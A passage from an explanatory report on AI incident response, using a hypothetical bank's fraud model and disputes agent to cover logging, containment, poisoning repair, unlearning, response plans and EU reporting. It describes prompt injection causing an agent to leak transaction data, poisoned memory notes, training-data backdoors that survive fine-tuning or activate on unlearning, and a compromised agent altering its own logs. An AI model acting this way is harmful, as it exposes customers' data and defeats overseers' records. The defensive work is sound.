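| Tool calls | The tools used, the details sent to them and their responses | Which cardholder's transactions the agent looked up and sent |
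| Memory | Every read and write | That the April reply used a note from 3 March |
| Delegation | The chain from the person or agent that started the task | Who gave the agent the job |
| Permissions | The identity behind each action and the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts | Whether the agent used its own access or an employee's |
| Autonomy | What the agent could do without approval, and what it did | Whether anyone approved the email |
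| Versions | The versions of tools, data sources and communication protocols | Whether an update changed the agent's behaviour |

Investigators need to know both what the design allowed and what happened. An agent may have access to twenty tools but use only two, or someone may have switched off a rule requiring approval.

A compromised agent might alter its own logs, and manipulated context may disappear when a task ends. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want tamper-resistant records. At the bank, separate software could write these records to storage that the agent cannot change. They also list the authentication tokens that tools use among the things to record. Storing working tokens would make the log attractive to thieves, so the bank could record a fingerprint of each token instead.

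The list is preliminary, and Pustozerova and colleagues leave open which items should be compulsory. They also point out that a log of low-level events may be hard to interpret. An entry such as "clicked at this position on the page" is of little use unless investigators can tell that the button there was labelled "approve".

### Replaying a system with random outputs

The fraud model gives the same score each time it receives the same input. A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so an agent may leak data once and behave properly on the next run. Its tools may also return different information a month later. Investigators can avoid this by giving the agent the saved tool responses, but the randomness in the model remains.

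If an email makes the agent leak data with probability *p*, the number of replays needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak is

*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *p*).

For a success rate of 0.2%, *n* is about 1,500. If the bank's investigators ran only 100 replays of an email with that success rate, they would see no leak about 82% of the time, so a set of replays without a leak doesn't rule the email out. A leak during a replay shows that the email may have been the cause, and the case is stronger if the leaks stop when investigators remove the email. The saved outputs remain the best evidence of what the agent did on the day, especially if the supplier has since withdrawn that version of the model.

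### Log retention and privacy

The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, it does not require those logs to cover tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Later amendments have postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others.

If the bank deleted its logs after six months and noticed the leak on 20 October, it would have lost the records of both the March email and the April reply. Keeping everything for longer would help investigators but put more people's information at risk. The logs would contain cardholders' transactions, employees' questions and strangers' emails. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires organisations to limit the personal data they process to what is necessary. Pustozerova and colleagues say researchers have not yet studied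 this conflict in depth. They also distinguish between the evidence an organisation keeps and the part it discloses in a report, since an attacker might cause an incident to get confidential information published.

The bank could keep the full text for a limited period, restrict who may read it, and keep times, versions, identities and fingerprints for longer. It could use a fingerprint to confirm that a recovered copy of an email matches the one the agent read, but not to restore a deleted email. If the full text had been deleted by October, the bank could still show that the agent had saved its note just after reading a particular email on 3 March, but it would need another copy of that email to prove its contents.

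## Stopping the harm and restoring the system

Containment means stopping an incident from doing further harm before anyone knows the cause. The bank can stop its agent from sending more transactions before it recovers the fraudster's deleted email. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents puts containment first, with the investigation running alongside it. Restoring the system comes later and can be harder than restoring an office computer, because the bank may have no clean version of its model to return to.

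### Six ways to contain an incident

The table runs from the mildest step to the most severe.

| Step | Example at the bank | Cost | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit queries | Allow five payment attempts per card per hour | Some honest customers have to wait | A poisoned model, or an attacker who needs one attempt or has many accounts |
| Filter inputs | Refuse late-night gift-card orders with one shop | Honest customers lose those orders | The same attack with other goods or other wording |
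| Remove tools or permissions | Stop the disputes agent from emailing outsiders | Employees write the emails | Wrong summaries, or the use of credentials already stolen |
| Require human approval | Have an investigator check each suspicious payment | Staff time and delay | Copying of the model, or an attack whose result looks ordinary to the investigator |
| Switch to a simpler fallback | Screen payments with fixed rules | More errors of both kinds | Thieves who work out the rules |
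| Shut down | Turn off the agent, or decline every payment | The whole service | Harm that has already left the system, such as leaked data |

Some of these drawbacks are easy to estimate. In the earlier example, 200 of each day's 2,000 late-night gift-card orders were attacks. At five minutes an order, checking all 2,000 would take 167 hours a day, or about 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Refusing them all would need no staff but would turn away 1,800 genuine orders a day.

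A fallback to fixed rules affects every payment. If the bank handles a million payments a day, and its rules are wrong 3% of the time and its model 2%, switching to the rules adds 10,000 errors a day to prevent 200 successful attacks. Even if a successful attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary error, the rules are worth using only if they are wrong less than 2.2% of the time. The bank should therefore choose the narrowest step that covers the attack, unless it has reason to think the damage is much wider than it can see.

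In an abstract published by NIST (2026), Kyriakos Lambros of Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, argues that responders have to contain an agent by restricting what it is authorised to do, instead of isolating part of the network as they would for an office computer. The bank's agent leaked transactions through an inbox and a database that it had permission to use. Removing its permission to email outsiders would stop the leak and still let it summarise cases for employees.

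The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, suggests switching a suspect agent to read-only tools, requiring approval for high-impact actions and replacing the credentials that its connectors use. It also says containment should be reversible. An agent with read-only tools can still leak data. In the EchoLeak demonstration, Copilot only read files and wrote an answer, and the data escaped when the employee's software loaded an image.

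Containment can also destroy evidence. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from CoSAI, an industry coalition hosted by the standards body OASIS, recommends resetting a compromised assistant's memory, quarantining a suspect document source and disabling an agent's tools. It recommends making forensic copies first. If the bank wiped its agent's memory without a copy, it would lose the note of 3 March, which explains the leak.

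An organisation may sometimes prefer to wait before stopping an attack. *Phase III* (2020), a checklist from the law firm bnh.ai, has responders follow a plan agreed in advance, either "Watch and Learn" or "Disrupt and Disconnect". Watching the gift-card thief for a week might reveal his other accounts to the bank, while blocking him at once would alert him. But if each of his 200 daily frauds costs $100, that week costs $140,000. The case for watching is much weaker when personal data has leaked, because the people harmed have not agreed to the delay.

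### The short-term containment plan

AI systems are so complicated that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, as Brennen (2026) explains in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, describing what to do with the system during that time.

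Responders will often start out not knowing whether they face an attack, so the plan has to work when the cause is unknown. In a 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, In-Q-Tel and bnh.ai found that 95% involved no attacker, though public reports probably miss many attacks. Most of the six steps above limit the harm whether or not there is an attacker.

The bank could write its plan around the decisions that its model makes. If gift-card fraud jumps, investigators review those orders. If losses continue in other categories, the bank switches those categories to fixed rules. It starts declining payments only if the rules fail too. The plan would give the daily cost and number of staff for each step. bnh.ai's *Phase I* (2020) recommends that organisations record the estimated business impact of disconnecting each model, and have a "kill switch" and a way for people to appeal against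 a model's decisions.

Each step also has to be sustainable. Twenty-one investigators can probably drop their other work for an afternoon, but not for three weeks. Fixed rules that nobody has updated for two years may no longer work, so the bank would have to run them regularly on recent payments to know their error rate. These rehearsals would also let staff measure how quickly they could halt an AI system, a question that more than half of ISACA's respondents could not answer.

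### Why there is seldom a patch

An engineer can usually fix a defect in a program by finding and changing the faulty lines. A model's weakness is harder to fix because it lies in the learned parameters, each of which affects many answers. This is true even of the toy fraud model, which has only three parameters. It computes *z* = 0.4*x₁* + 0.6*x₂* − 3 and declines a payment when *z* exceeds about 2.2. The thief's $800 payment, made 300 km from the cardholder's home, was approved because its *z* was 2.0.

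An engineer could change the −3 to −2.7. The thief's payment then gives *z* = 3.2 + 1.8 − 2.7 = 2.3, and the bank declines it. He tries $750, *z* falls to 2.1, and the bank approves the payment. The bank also declines an honest customer's $1,250 purchase in her home town, which the old model approved, because *z* is now 5 − 2.7 = 2.3. The change has moved the boundary, but the thief can still find a payment that the bank will approve. A rule that blocked only payments of exactly $800 at 300 km would not have affected the customer, but it would have been even easier to avoid.

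Patches exist for the software around a model. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, and an organisation can update a library that has a known flaw. But a filter that stops one injected email doesn't change how the language model behind it processes the next one.

The bank also has to check that the repaired model still classifies ordinary payments well, including those in small groups whose errors barely change the average. The bank then has to repeat the attack with variations, since the model may catch the original payment but miss similar ones. CoSAI recommends red-team exercises and attempts to reproduce the attack before a system returns to service. If the bank tries 300 random variations and none gets through, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such variations work, although an attacker who searches for those may still find them.

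### Rollback, retraining and fine-tuning

Rollback, which means returning to an earlier version of a model, its data or its configuration, is the quickest repair. It works only if the organisation kept a version from before the attack, and it discards everything the model has learned since. It also has to cover the affected component. Restoring an old language model would leave the poisoned note in the bank agent's memory.

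Retraining on cleaned data keeps what the model learned from recent records. This is little extra work for the bank, which retrains every week anyway, but the developer of a large language model might have to repeat months of work. Finding all the poison is difficult. In the gift-card example, 95 of the 100 original records were frauds, and the criminal added 15 harmless orders. Even if investigators remove only ten of those 15, frauds make up 95 of the remaining 105 records, so the score rises to 0.905 and the bank declines gift-card orders like these again.

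Larger models may recover less well when some of the poisoned data remains. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which 1% of the training data had been manipulated, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples was not enough to remove the harm. Many honest records of the same kind offset the effect of the gift-card orders, but a backdoor's trigger may appear nowhere else in the data, so nothing offsets the few poisoned examples that remain. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that a retrained model is not a gold standard when unidentified poison stays in the data.

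Fine-tuning the existing model on data believed to be clean costs much less than retraining from scratch, but it does not reliably remove a backdoor. For example, the backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted in agents survived post-training on clean data.

### The evidence on unlearning

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if certain records had never been in its training data. Researchers developed it largely for privacy, so that a company could honour a deletion request without retraining the model. If it also removed the effects of poisoned data, a developer could repair a large model for much less than the cost of retraining it.

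In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods. They poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the data for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a small language model that they trained to judge film reviews. The test conditions were generous, because each method received the complete list of poisoned examples and up to a tenth of the computation used in the original training. No method consistently matched retraining.

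The table gives results for one attack, in which 1,250 altered images out of 50,000 made the classifier worse at everything.

| Repair | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Full retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean images | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a "student" model under a "teacher" | 84.2% |
| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
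| Last layers retrained from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which reverses the training steps for the poisoned images | 10.0%, the same as guessing |

Three of the repairs left the model worse than the poison had. Fine-tuning, which here means further training on clean images, typically failed to remove the attack's effect when the attacker wanted only certain chosen images misclassified. It still looks nearly as good as full retraining, and the model's general accuracy remained competitive in these cases, so a company that checked only accuracy would have put the model back into service with the attack still working.

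Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples do, so a short repair can't bring them all the way back. Poisoned examples also move the parameters in directions in which clean data hardly moves them. Similarly, further training on a million grocery payments would do little to change what the bank's model has learned about gift cards at night.

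Their results also cast doubt on how developers usually check unlearning, which is to test whether an attacker can still tell that a record was in the training data. Most of the methods did well on this test. But when the researchers hid faint random noise in some training examples and looked for traces of it in the repaired models, they found that none of the methods had fully removed it.

Goel and colleagues had more encouraging results with selective synaptic dampening (SSD), which weakens the parameters most closely tied to the unwanted examples. It removed a simple backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) refined SSD and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. But SSD was also one of the eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, and it did not fully remove their subtler attacks from the image classifier. Success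 seems to depend heavily on the type of poison, which investigators may not know.

*MUBox* (2025), a comparison of unlearning methods, supports this reading. Its results varied widely with the attack and its setting, even though the study assumed that the owners knew exactly which data were poisoned. One method lost accuracy when the number of falsely labelled images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. In *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021), unlearning also reduced the damage from false labels but did not fully remove it.

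Unlearning can help an attacker. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor that comes with camouflage records to suppress it. The model passes its tests, but the backdoor becomes active once someone has the camouflage records unlearned. A company that honours deletion requests by unlearning the records might carry out the last step of the attack itself.

The bank has little reason to prefer unlearning, since a full retraining takes one night. If a model is too large to retrain, unlearning may serve as a temporary measure, provided the developer tests it against the attack itself.

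### Poison found after 120 days

A slower version of the gift-card attack shows why the bank's records matter as much as its repair method. The criminal places his 15 orders on day 0. The bank retrains its model on day 6 and every week after that. An investigator finds the orders on day 120. By then the bank has retrained 17 times, most recently on day 118. Each retraining uses the last 26 weeks of payments, so all 17 versions have learned from the criminal's orders.

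The bank deletes logs and old models after 90 days, so it has no logs from before day 30. Four poisoned versions of the model were in use between day 7 and day 30. The payments themselves are still in the training data, but the bank no longer has the model's scores or exact inputs. It also can't roll back to a clean version, because the 13 versions it still has all date from after the attack.

Removing the 15 orders and retraining may not help. Suppose 40 frauds that the poisoned models approved went undisputed, so the bank recorded them as genuine. Without the 15 orders, only 95 of the 140 records are labelled as fraud, so the new model gives such payments a score of about 0.68 and goes on approving them. Six mislabelled frauds would be enough to keep the score below 0.9.

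Routinely keeping signed snapshots and data lineage records would change the outcome. A signed snapshot is a saved copy of a model, its training data and its settings, with a digital signature that reveals any later change. A data lineage record shows where each row of data came from, how it got its label and which model versions were trained on it.

| Question on day 120 | With 90-day logs and models only | With signed snapshots and lineage |
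|---|---|---|
| Which versions are suspect? | All that remain | The 17 trained since day 0 |
| Is there a clean one? | No | Yes, from the Sunday before day 0 |
| What happened in the first month? | The bank has the payments but not the scores | The bank rescores the payments with the five versions then in use, one clean and four poisoned |
| Which labels are doubtful? | Any undisputed payment | Undisputed gift-card orders that a suspect version approved |

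The clean model is now more than 17 weeks old. If drift has raised its error rate from 2% to 2.1%, a complete rollback would cause 1,000 extra errors a day, five times as many as the 200 in the earlier attack. The bank can avoid most of them by using the clean model only for late-night gift-card orders and keeping the current one for everything else. This is safe only if the poison affected nothing else, which the bank can check by comparing the two models' answers. The bank then labels the doubtful orders by hand, retrains without the criminal's orders and tests the result.

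A signature shows only that nobody has altered a snapshot since the bank saved it, and it is worthless if an intruder can get the signing key. Storage should be affordable, because 25 of the 26 weeks in each training set also appear in the next week's set, so the bank only has to add the new rows and any corrected labels. Keeping personal data still carries privacy risks.

Published guidance gives limited help with such a case. CoSAI recommends keeping secure backups and regularly testing that they can be restored. But its sample playbook for poisoned training data ends once a person has confirmed that the data look poisoned, so it doesn't cover the bank's hardest decisions, which come after that.

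### Incident response inside an agent

An agent can do a lot of damage in the minutes before a person responds. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that builds detection, containment and recovery into the agent's loop of planning, acting and observing the result.

1. A developer writes rules. Each names a tool, describes an incident in plain language and gives the response.
2. After the agent uses that tool, it checks whether the description fits what has just happened.
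3. If it does, the agent carries out the response and abandons its task.
4. The agent then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

For example, if a coding agent copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder, AIR makes it delete the copy and look for others. AIR also blocks later plans to copy files from system folders before the agent can act on them.

The researchers tested AIR on three kinds of agent, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. The totals below add up the paper's results for each type of risk.

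| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Contained and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 | All 122 in the seven categories where repair was possible |
| Simulated household robot | 143 | 143 | 134 |
| Web browsing | 47 | 44 | 43 |

AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, although the browsing agent failed 27 of its 35 safe tasks for other reasons. The checks made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer. When the researchers ran the same sample of 100 risky coding tasks three times, incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none as the agent added rules. Because the tasks were the same each time, this is stronger evidence that AIR can prevent repeat incidents than that it can handle new ones.

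The household robot's success rate fell from 92.3% to 81.0% when it had to work out its own response instead of following a written one. The paper also reports a fall for the browsing agent, from 97.7% to 76.6%, but the higher figure seems to leave out incidents that AIR never detected. Measured against all 47 incidents, it would be about 91%.

The results may not hold against a determined attacker. Developers wrote the rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of each risk, an advantage the bank would not have. When GPT-5 wrote the rules, detection ranged from 85% to 96%, and some of its responses were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file. More seriously, the agent judges its own actions. If an email has led the bank's agent to treat merchants as entitled to transaction histories, the same model may not classify sending one as an incident. Xiao and colleagues suggest referring uncertain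 cases to a person, but a deceived model may not flag the case as uncertain. A separate checker that never sees the email would be harder to fool.

### Effects that nobody can undo

AIR checks for an incident after the agent has acted. The researchers counted no repairs in 18 of the 25 coding categories, because the effects, such as sensitive files being posted online, could not be undone.

The bank can delete a poisoned note, cancel a stolen credential and refund a cardholder. It can apologise for a declined payment and correct the record, but it can't undo the customer's failure to book a flight. It also can't undo a fraudster's reading of transactions or take back a copied model, and it may not be able to retrieve money that has gone abroad. Similarly, ending Cline's unauthorised release did not remove OpenClaw from the computers that had installed it.

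Delays can make some of these actions reversible. If the bank waits ten minutes before sending emails that contain customer data, and overnight before issuing large refunds, a check that runs after the agent's decision can still stop them. Merchants and customers then wait longer for legitimate replies and refunds of these kinds.

### When only the supplier can change the model

The bank rents the language model behind its disputes agent, so it can't retrain the model, inspect its training data or roll it back to a version the supplier has withdrawn. CoSAI accordingly makes suppliers responsible for the model's robustness and the servers' security, and customers responsible for their prompts, the data they supply, their own filters and detecting incidents.

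That leaves the bank with more control than it might expect. It can remove the agent's tools, cut off a poisoned document source, clear the memory or add an approval step. It can also withdraw the agent, as Cline did, and send the cases back to employees. If it has tested another supplier's model in advance, it can switch to that. The new model would still read the old notes, so the bank has to clean the memory before it switches.

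If the supplier announces a repair, the bank should test it with the email that caused the leak, some variations of that email and a set of ordinary disputes. The bank may also want to stay on one version of the model, so that an update can't change the agent's behaviour without warning. But that version keeps its weaknesses, and staying on it may mean going without the repair.

The merchant ratings that the bank buys for its fraud model create a similar dependence. If the supplier's ratings become unreliable, the bank can't simply leave them out, because its model has learned to use them. Every Sunday, the bank could train a backup model that doesn't use the ratings. The backup would probably be somewhat less accurate, but the bank could switch to it without waiting for the supplier to find the fault.

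## What an incident-response plan should contain

An incident-response plan should list the emergency arrangements an organisation has made in advance and name the people who may use them. A bank, for example, can switch to a backup model only if somebody has already trained one, and can phone its supplier at night only if somebody has asked for the number.

### Four guidance documents

CoSAI's long, technical framework of October 2025 maps AI incidents onto NIST's response functions. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, published the *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025), which its contributors wrote because they found little public guidance for security teams. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises in which people from companies and governments talked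 through imaginary AI incidents. The agency then produced the 33-page *JCDC AI Collaborative Playbook*, which the news site Executive Gov summarises. Microsoft's 2026 account explains how the company's responders work.

| Guidance | What it asks for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | An inventory, assigned roles, logging, playbooks, recovery in stages, quarterly exercises | Plans for systems other than language models, and the EU's AI Act |
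| OWASP | An inventory, severity scores, an estimate of the blast radius, and separate steps for attacks on systems, supply chains and model providers | Ordinary response steps, which it assumes the organisation already has |
| CISA | Details to share with the government and other companies | The organisation's own repairs, since its subject is collaboration |
| Microsoft | One person in command, early containment, repairs in three stages, monitoring after each stage | Inventories, supplier contracts and reporting laws |

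Neither CoSAI nor OWASP wrote mainly for a model like the bank's fraud screen. CoSAI lists drift and poisoned training data as incidents, but its plan covers only language models, document search and agents. The bank can use CoSAI's roles and exercises for both of its systems, but it has to write its own response steps for the fraud model.

### A separate plan or an extension

Some of this guidance favours a plan specifically for AI. CoSAI calls a specialised framework "a necessity". IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, argues in *AI incident response plans* that security plans cover too few kinds of failure, because they deal with hacking and data breaches, while AI systems can also discriminate, injure people or become less accurate as their training data age. It suggests putting a chief risk officer or an AI governance committee in charge of the plan.

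An incident-response plan should cover harmful failures as well as attacks. OWASP gives the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which invented a policy on fares for bereaved travellers. A tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on it. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, so a security team might reasonably have considered the incident someone else's job. Most of the public AI incidents that In-Q-Tel and bnh.ai analysed in 2021 also involved no attacker. According to Microsoft, harms such as dangerous instructions don't fit neatly under confidentiality, integrity or availability, so responders who have only those categories will file them under "other".

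Other authors would extend the existing plan. Microsoft finds that most of the old principles, such as clear command and early containment, still work. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), written by consultants at Deloitte Italy, proposes a 90-day extension, with an inventory and a check of the logs in the first month, containment playbooks in the second, and a rehearsal in the third.

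Extending the existing incident-response plan, rather than writing a separate one for machine learning, has a practical advantage when nobody yet knows what has happened. A malicious software package might steal a bank's passwords, alter its training data or do both. With two plans, the bank could end up with two people in command, or with two teams that each expect the other to act. Cline had to remove an AI agent and cancel ordinary credentials, so it needed both kinds of response at once.

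IAPP and CoSAI both start from established approaches to incident response. IAPP uses the six traditional stages, and CoSAI adapts NIST's functions. They differ mainly over who should own the plan and whether it should cover failures without an attacker. It makes sense for the bank to have one plan and one commander, with a separate playbook for each AI system. The plan should cover any serious AI failure, whatever its cause. A hospital that already has a patient-safety team might prefer to have that team lead the response when diagnostic models fail, provided that it calls in security staff early.

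### The inventory and the people in charge

Without an inventory, responders may not know which decisions depend on a compromised model or which supplier to call. The bank's inventory could begin with these two systems.

| Entry | Fraud model | Disputes agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of card fraud | Head of disputes |
| Data | 26 weeks of payments, with labels from disputes | Disputes inbox, transaction database, saved notes |
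| Supplier | Merchant ratings | Language model |
| What it can do | Approve or decline any card payment | Read transactions, email merchants, save notes |
| Who uses the results | Teams that set credit limits and close accounts | Employees and merchants |
| Fallback | Backup model without ratings, then fixed rules | Employees handle the cases |

The row on what each system can do will save time during an investigation. Meghnagi and colleagues point out that investigators have to ask what an attacker could have reached through the agent, as well as what he did. IAPP notes that staff for this work are always limited, so an organisation with hundreds of models can begin with those that could do the most damage.

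The plan should also prevent delays while people look for someone authorised to stop the model. In CoSAI's sample chart of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, a machine learning engineer carries it out, and the legal team gives advice. Outside office hours, waiting for a lawyer could expose the bank to hours of fraud, so the plan should let the manager on duty stop the model first and take legal advice afterwards.

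The plan can give the duty manager limited power to act. For example, the duty manager might be allowed to refuse one type of order for up to 24 hours, while only the head of card fraud or a named deputy could move every payment to fixed rules. According to Meghnagi and colleagues, an AI incident naturally has at least four owners: the security operations centre, the AI platform team, the application's owner, and the privacy or legal office. Microsoft recommends putting a single commander in charge, who need not be the best technical expert present.

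Microsoft also asks organisations to plan for responders' welfare. Some AI incidents expose responders to violent or exploitative material for days, and tired people make worse decisions. Scheduled breaks and handovers help with both the exposure and the fatigue.

### Triggers and severity levels

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) divides AI incidents into attacks on the AI, misuse of the AI or its data, and malfunctions. Responders often can't tell these apart on the first day. If a plan starts only when someone has proved an attack, engineers have to finish most of the investigation before the response can begin.

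Published definitions differ on this point. Meghnagi and colleagues define an AI security incident as a compromise through an attack specific to AI. OWASP includes any event in which an AI system's behaviour leads to "unintended, harmful, or risk-elevating outcomes". The bank's eleven disputed gift-card orders already meet OWASP's definition, although nobody yet knows their cause.

A numerical trigger is easier to apply than either definition. If a shop normally has two disputed orders a week and the disputes are independent, the weekly number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of eight or more is about 0.1%. For a bank watching 1,000 such shops, a trigger set at eight would produce about one false alarm a week, which a clerk can easily check. A trigger set at six would produce about 17. Eleven disputes in one week would set off both triggers.

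The plan also needs a monitored address for reports from outsiders. Microsoft warns that an organisation without suitable monitoring may first hear of an incident from customers or social media. Cline left a researcher's report unanswered for 39 days.

The plan should also define severity levels, so that responders don't treat every incident alike or rank incidents by technical difficulty. Microsoft notes that a wrong answer about medicine is more serious than the same kind of mistake in a trivia quiz. OWASP's method, which Meghnagi and colleagues describe, scores an incident from 1 to 4 on five scales: the AI's performance; data and intellectual property; availability; reputation and finance; and the effort of repair. The highest score determines the severity, so an incident with scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 4 counts as critical, even though its average of 1.6 would make it look minor.

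All five scales measure effects on the organisation or its systems, but none directly measures harm to outsiders, such as a customer stranded abroad with a declined card. The bank could use four levels that measure this harm directly.

| Level | Harm and reach | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No effect outside the bank | The agent misreads an email, and an employee corrects its draft |
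| Medium | A few known people, and the bank can put everything right | The model wrongly declines 30 grocery payments |
| High | An unknown number of people, or harm that nobody can undo | The model approves one type of fraud, and nobody knows for how long |
| Critical | Serious harm to many people, or an outsider in control of a system that could cause it | An injected email controls an agent that can read every cardholder's transactions |

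The critical level includes harm that has not yet happened. Meghnagi and colleagues likewise want severity to reflect what a compromised model could reach as well as what it has done.

### Evidence, fallbacks and suppliers

Microsoft recommends containing an incident before making forensic copies, while CoSAI recommends copying first, and this advice conflicts if copying takes hours. An organisation can avoid most of the conflict by making the command that halts a system also save its settings, memory and recent logs. Microsoft also recommends settling privacy questions before an incident, because minimal logging and short retention periods leave investigators with less to examine.

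The plan should name the tools investigators will use to examine the evidence. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a commercial language model may refuse to analyse malicious prompts because its safety rules treat them as harmful requests. They suggest arranging access to another model, such as an open one on an isolated computer. CoSAI adds that attackers can also target the AI tools investigators use. An email with injected instructions that worked on the bank's agent might also work on the model used to examine it.

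For each fallback, the plan should give the date of the last test, the measured error rate and the number of staff needed per day, so that nobody switches to rules that no longer work. For agents, Meghnagi and colleagues recommend a way to cut off a single connector within minutes without reinstalling the whole application.

The bank's contract with its supplier matters when only the supplier can repair the model. *AI Security Priorities* lists steps for AI providers to take, such as retraining a model, rolling it back or restricting what an agent can do. CoSAI recommends contracts that define each party's role in an incident. The bank should try to get four things in writing: a contact who answers at night, a deadline for the supplier to warn the bank of a compromise, advance notice of model changes, and a period for which the supplier will keep records of the bank's requests. A large supplier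 may refuse some of these terms, leaving the bank to rely on the steps it can take alone.

### Returning to service and telling people

Organisations under pressure to restore a service may accept the first repair that seems to work. Microsoft divides its repairs into three stages. In the first hour, responders block known harmful inputs and restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they search for related cases and widen the restrictions. They then repair the source of the problem, which takes longer. Microsoft calls blocking lists "a losing proposition" as a permanent fix because attackers adapt.

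The bank can write its conditions for restoring the fraud model in advance.

1. The retrained model declines the eleven disputed orders and all of 300 variations on them.
2. Its error rate is no higher than before the attack, both for all payments and for gift-card orders alone.
3. Someone who did not work on the repair approves the return.
4. Investigators keep checking a sample of gift-card orders for an agreed period.

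The first two conditions belong in what Meghnagi and colleagues call a regression suite, a set of tests that a system must pass before every release.

The length of the final period depends on how rare the remaining failures might be. Suppose the bank's repaired agent still leaks data in one reply out of 1,000, and employees check 200 replies a day. They would need to check about 3,000 replies, which would take 15 days, to have a 95% chance of seeing a leak, so a first weekend without one would be weak evidence that the repair had worked.

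The plan also has to cover people who don't know they were harmed by the model's errors. Cardholders who overlooked a fraudulent charge will not ask for their money back, and a customer whose card was declined may blame the shop. The bank should search its records for both groups and notify them instead of waiting for complaints. Each notice should explain which decision was wrong, what the bank has done about it, and how to ask for a person to review it. CoSAI recommends preparing templates, and Microsoft advises responders to separate what they know from what they suspect. The bank should leave out details that would help a thief, such as the score at which it declines a payment.

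### A tabletop exercise for the fraud model

CoSAI recommends quarterly exercises with people from across the organisation. The following exercise takes about two hours and needs the fraud manager, a data scientist, a security responder, a lawyer, and someone from customer service. A facilitator reads out the messages one at a time without revealing the cause.

| Time in the story | Message | Decision required | What a poor answer reveals |
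|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, 09:10 | Eleven cardholders have disputed late-night gift-card orders with one shop. The model approved all eleven, and the servers look normal. | Is this an incident, and who leads? | If the group waits for proof of an attack, the trigger is too strict. |
| 09:40 | The bank will delete its oldest logs tonight and retrain the model on Sunday. | What should the bank save, and who can stop the deletion? | If nobody knows who runs the deletion job, the evidence is at risk. |
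| 10:30 | The bank expects 2,000 late-night gift-card orders tonight, of which about 200 may be fraudulent. | Refuse them, check them or let them through? | If the group has to find an executive, nobody present has enough authority. If it chooses checks without naming 21 investigators, the fallback exists only on paper. |
| 11:15 | The supplier of merchant ratings says that it updated its own model last week. | What should the bank ask, and should it stop using the ratings? | If the only contact is a salesperson, the contract needs work. If the group declares the cause found, it is guessing. |
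| 13:00 | An older model declines all eleven orders. Fifteen undisputed orders with the same shop entered the training data in between. | Does the severity change, and which past decisions need review? | If the group reviews only the eleven disputed orders, it has overlooked victims who haven't complained. |
| 14:30 | A journalist asks whether someone has hacked the bank's AI. Sixty customers complain that the bank refused genuine orders last month. | Who hears what, and from whom? | If the group drafts a statement for the press but nothing for customers, the plan neglects the people affected. |
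| 16:00 | The lawyer asks when the bank first became aware of the problem. | Which authorities need a report, and by when? | If nobody wrote down 09:10, the bank may miscalculate a legal deadline. |
| Sunday, 22:00 | A model retrained without the fifteen orders declines the eleven disputed ones. Its overall accuracy is normal. | Does it go live on Monday? | If the group approves it on overall accuracy, it has no proper test for a repair. |

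The facilitator should sometimes change the ending so that there was no attack. In one version, the fifteen orders came from a school buying raffle prizes, and a fault in the shop's data feed had given every payment the wrong time. Most of a group's early decisions should be the same with either ending. If its plan works only when there is a criminal, the exercise has shown the bank a weakness in the plan.

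Discussing an incident does not show whether the equipment works, so CoSAI separates discussions from technical drills, in which staff practise containment and recovery and measure how long they take. After this exercise, engineers could copy the evidence from a test server, switch the server to fixed rules and time both steps. Meghnagi and colleagues suggest another scenario for the bank's agent, in which a document with hidden instructions makes the agent leak data.

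### Reporting duties in the EU and the US

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. But a set of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the Act's Chapter III requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Chapter III also contains the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so it is unclear how much Article 73 requires in the meantime. Even afterwards, the bank's fraud model would probably not be covered by the duty, because the entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

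Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", must report serious incidents through a separate channel, to the EU's AI Office. Commitment 9 of the EU's code of practice explains how they can meet this duty under the Act. Pustozerova and colleagues consider it the most detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. The bank has no duty under Commitment 9, but the supplier of its language model may.

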